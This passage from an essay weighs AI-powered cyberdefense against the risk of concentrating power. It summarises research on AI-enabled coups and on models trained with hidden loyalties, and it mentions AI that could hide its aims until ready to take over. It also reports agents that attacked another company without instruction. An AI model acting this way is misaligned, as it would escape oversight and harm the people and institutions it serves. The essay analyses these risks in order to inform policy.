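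Installing a repair goes further than deleting a file, because it changes a program that somebody's business depends on. If one repair in 1,000 breaks something and a government repairs two million servers, 2,000 owners will have systems broken by a change they didn't make. Leaving the servers alone could be worse, since an attacker who takes over an unrepaired machine can use it against others. A law could require a judge's approval for each flaw, limit officials to the official fix, and make them notify owners, pay for damage, and publish a record of every machine they entered. The strictest of these conditions would slow the response in an emergency like October's, when attackers had exploits before most owners had the fix.

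### Coups without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research group Forethought, describes the most extreme danger. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the government running, and the attempt can fail if enough soldiers or officials refuse. AI systems that could do this work would let a small group seize power without persuading anyone.

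The paper identifies three ways this could happen:

- A head of state or other leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to that person rather than to the law.
- Someone who trains a model could give it a hidden loyalty that survives as the model spreads through an army or a government.
- A few people at a company or in a government could have exclusive use of abilities such as cyberattack, weapons design and strategic planning.

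Defending everyone with a frontier system could contribute to all three. It puts AI systems inside important institutions, gives people a reason to trust those systems, and depends on a few developers having abilities that others lack. Trusted access makes those abilities a little less concentrated because many organizations have them at once. But the developer runs the model and can cut those organizations off, as Anthropic's partners discovered in June.

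The authors recommend that developers share capabilities with several independent groups, test models for secret loyalties, and tell outsiders what their models can do and how they are using their computing power. They also want militaries to buy AI from more than one provider, and governments to avoid a single centralized AI project unless other risks make it necessary.

The argument depends on AI systems far more capable and reliable than those of 2026. A person who took over a country's refrigerators or websites would still face its army. However, contracts that give a defender access to a power grid may last for many years, and the defender's AI will improve during that time.

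### A lead for democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain an advantage in powerful AI, perhaps a temporary one. It would do this by securing its chip supply, building quickly, and denying or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to become militarily superior, and would offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in return for their support, until even its adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to compete.

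Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that nobody can win such a race. He argued that nobody knows how to control AI that surpasses people at everything, so whichever side builds it first will lose control of it, and so will everyone else. He favored developing specialized, controllable AI under binding safety standards. OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face without being told to, which gives his objection more weight, though they were far from the systems he had in mind.

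The coalition also has an internal weakness, because Amodei's plan needs its members to trust whoever holds the lead with military superiority. In June 2026 Washington cut off French hospitals and Japanese banks as abruptly as it would have cut off an enemy. It also cut off Anthropic, whose chief executive had proposed the coalition. The Stimson Center points out that the order came soon after a public quarrel over the military's use of Claude, so outsiders could reasonably suspect, though nobody has shown, that the government was disciplining Anthropic as well as protecting the country.

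The strategy still addresses a real problem. If democracies gave up their lead and an authoritarian government took it, the people who now worry about American power over their networks would have more reason to worry. Rules inside the coalition, such as a promise not to withdraw defensive models from members without notice, are therefore at least as urgent as the size of its lead.

### Spreading the defense instead

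In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should rely less on controlling AI and more on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on expected harms instead of demonstrated ones, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The June directive, which came after the essay, arguably does all three.

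Like Toner, they expect lasting controls to become more intrusive. A government might restrict open-weight models, then ordinary customers' use of hosted ones, and perhaps researchers' movements. It would have to do this again for each new technology. As a warning, they cite the US government's treatment of encryption in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of encryption software, sought a way to read everyone's messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. The restrictions were eventually lifted, and online banking now depends on encryption.

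They propose instead to extend AI-assisted security tests to schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and to pay people for reporting flaws beyond those in technology companies' products. They consider Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They also worry about relying on any single barrier, because one breakthrough that made training cheaper could break it, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared.

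People may suffer while resilience develops. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage and that teenagers brought down major websites before defenses improved. Society survived those attacks and learned from them, but it might not survive a pandemic. They answer that governments can act now on the steps a biological attacker must take after using AI, for example by screening DNA orders. They also admit that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work their plan requires. According to the Stimson Center, the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, by $700 million for 2027.

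Toner calls her own strategy of using adaptation buffers less authoritarian than lasting limits on spread. She is nearly as critical of people who merely say that such limits would be draconian and wouldn't work, because they have done nothing about the danger. She thinks many supporters of limits want only the short delay that she favors. She admits that a short delay may not leave enough time to prepare.

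Others see open-weight models as part of the defense. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that they give defenders the same class of abilities that attackers can get, and that these abilities would otherwise belong to a few rich organizations. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, had reason to agree after an open-weight model helped Hugging Face investigate July's break-in. Asked whether it was a concern that the model was Chinese, Brockman didn't answer directly and said that defenders needed the tools, according to Fortune (2026). Lambert also wrote in October that open models were providing balance between attack and defense. In April, however, he had found a Mythos-level open model a harder case than earlier scares (Interconnects, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*).

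The security company Semgrep tested what a small defender can do with one. It asked models to find places where an application lets users open records that aren't theirs, and scored them by rewarding real finds and penalizing false alarms. GLM-5.2, given a simple instruction, scored 39%, while the best Claude model, running in Anthropic's coding tool, scored 37%. GLM-5.2 cost about 17 cents per flaw found. Semgrep's own software, which points models at the riskiest parts of a program, made more difference than the choice of model. With it, GPT-5.5 scored 61% and Opus 4.8 scored 53%.

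This test was a single run on one kind of flaw, and Semgrep sells the software that did best. Still, a company that no developer had vetted could do useful work for a few dollars, and no government could switch off its model. Drew Dennison, Semgrep's co-founder, told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at building exploits. GLM-5.3 nearly closed that gap about two months later, so the same release now helps both attackers and defenders with more of their work.

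The risk of openness also depends on which danger matters most. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that criminals will use open-weight models to hack people and do billions of dollars in damage, but argues that society can wait to see the harm and then respond. Waiting for evidence would be foolish with an AI that planned to take over, because it would hide until it was ready. On this view, cybercrime is a weak reason to restrict open-weight models, but their help in building more dangerous AI could be a strong one.

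### Keeping defense from becoming control

The most obvious check is to have several providers, though how they divide the work matters as much as how many there are. Suppose that each year, every company protecting a power grid has a 2% chance of someone misusing its powers and a 10% chance of having to withdraw, perhaps because of a government order. If these events are independent, three ways of dividing the work give very different results.

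| Arrangement | Chance of misuse | Chance of losing protection |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 2% | 10% |
| Three companies, each able to act alone | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Three companies, any two of which must agree | 0.12% | 2.8% |

Giving three defenders full powers protects the grid from losing its defense, but any of the three could then betray it. Requiring two of them to agree is safer on both counts than having one defender, but slower. The companies also have to be different enough to fail separately. In June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A grid relying on three American providers might therefore have lost them all in the same month. The Japanese company Sakana AI already advertises a system that switches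 to other models when one becomes unavailable, and promises customers frontier abilities without the risk of export controls.

Outside auditors can check what customers can't see. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic told users when a security question had gone to a weaker model, but it gave no notice when it did the same to people it suspected of copying Fable 5's abilities into another model. Researchers objected, and the Stimson Center says Anthropic apologized and made these switches visible two days after the release. An auditor could have found the hidden switches earlier. Auditors could also check who had applied for trusted access and why the company refused applicants, what the defensive model did inside customers' networks, and who had looked at the list of unrepaired flaws.

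Companies' own checks aren't enough. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* reports that in July, the month its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed this risk. But an outside auditor that the developer pays and can dismiss has a reason to be lenient, and one that a government appoints might pass on secrets or look hardest at companies that had displeased the president.

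Disclosure deadlines stop a developer from indefinitely keeping a secret list of flaws it could use in attacks. PHP's maintainers would have met Anthropic's usual 90-day limit with 19 days to spare. Many other projects would miss it, and publishing their unrepaired flaws would let attackers exploit them. A developer could instead publish the age and severity of each overdue flaw without the details, so that outsiders could see the list growing and send help. Deadlines also need to bind governments. American agencies already have a process for deciding whether to reveal a flaw or keep it for spying, and a company's promise to publish doesn't bind an agency that received the flaw early and has started to use it.

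Public ownership would remove the profit motive and could extend protection to places that no company finds worth serving. Srinivas Mukkamala, who runs the security company Securin, compares AI access to vaccines, which governments treated as a public good instead of leaving them to people who could pay. But a government that owned the strongest model would also control the police, the army and the tax records, which is close to the centralized project that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns against.

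A public service could be much smaller than that. SC Media reports that CISA began using Mythos to scan government systems after the June controls ended. A similar agency could buy access from several developers, scan any hospital or town that asked, give the results to the owner and delete its own copy once the repairs were made. Hugging Face recommends agents that can take only actions people have listed in advance, with a person approving some of them. A scanner that can read a network but can't change it would fit that description. The owner would still need someone to make the repairs, and the agency would need money for repairs as well as scanning.
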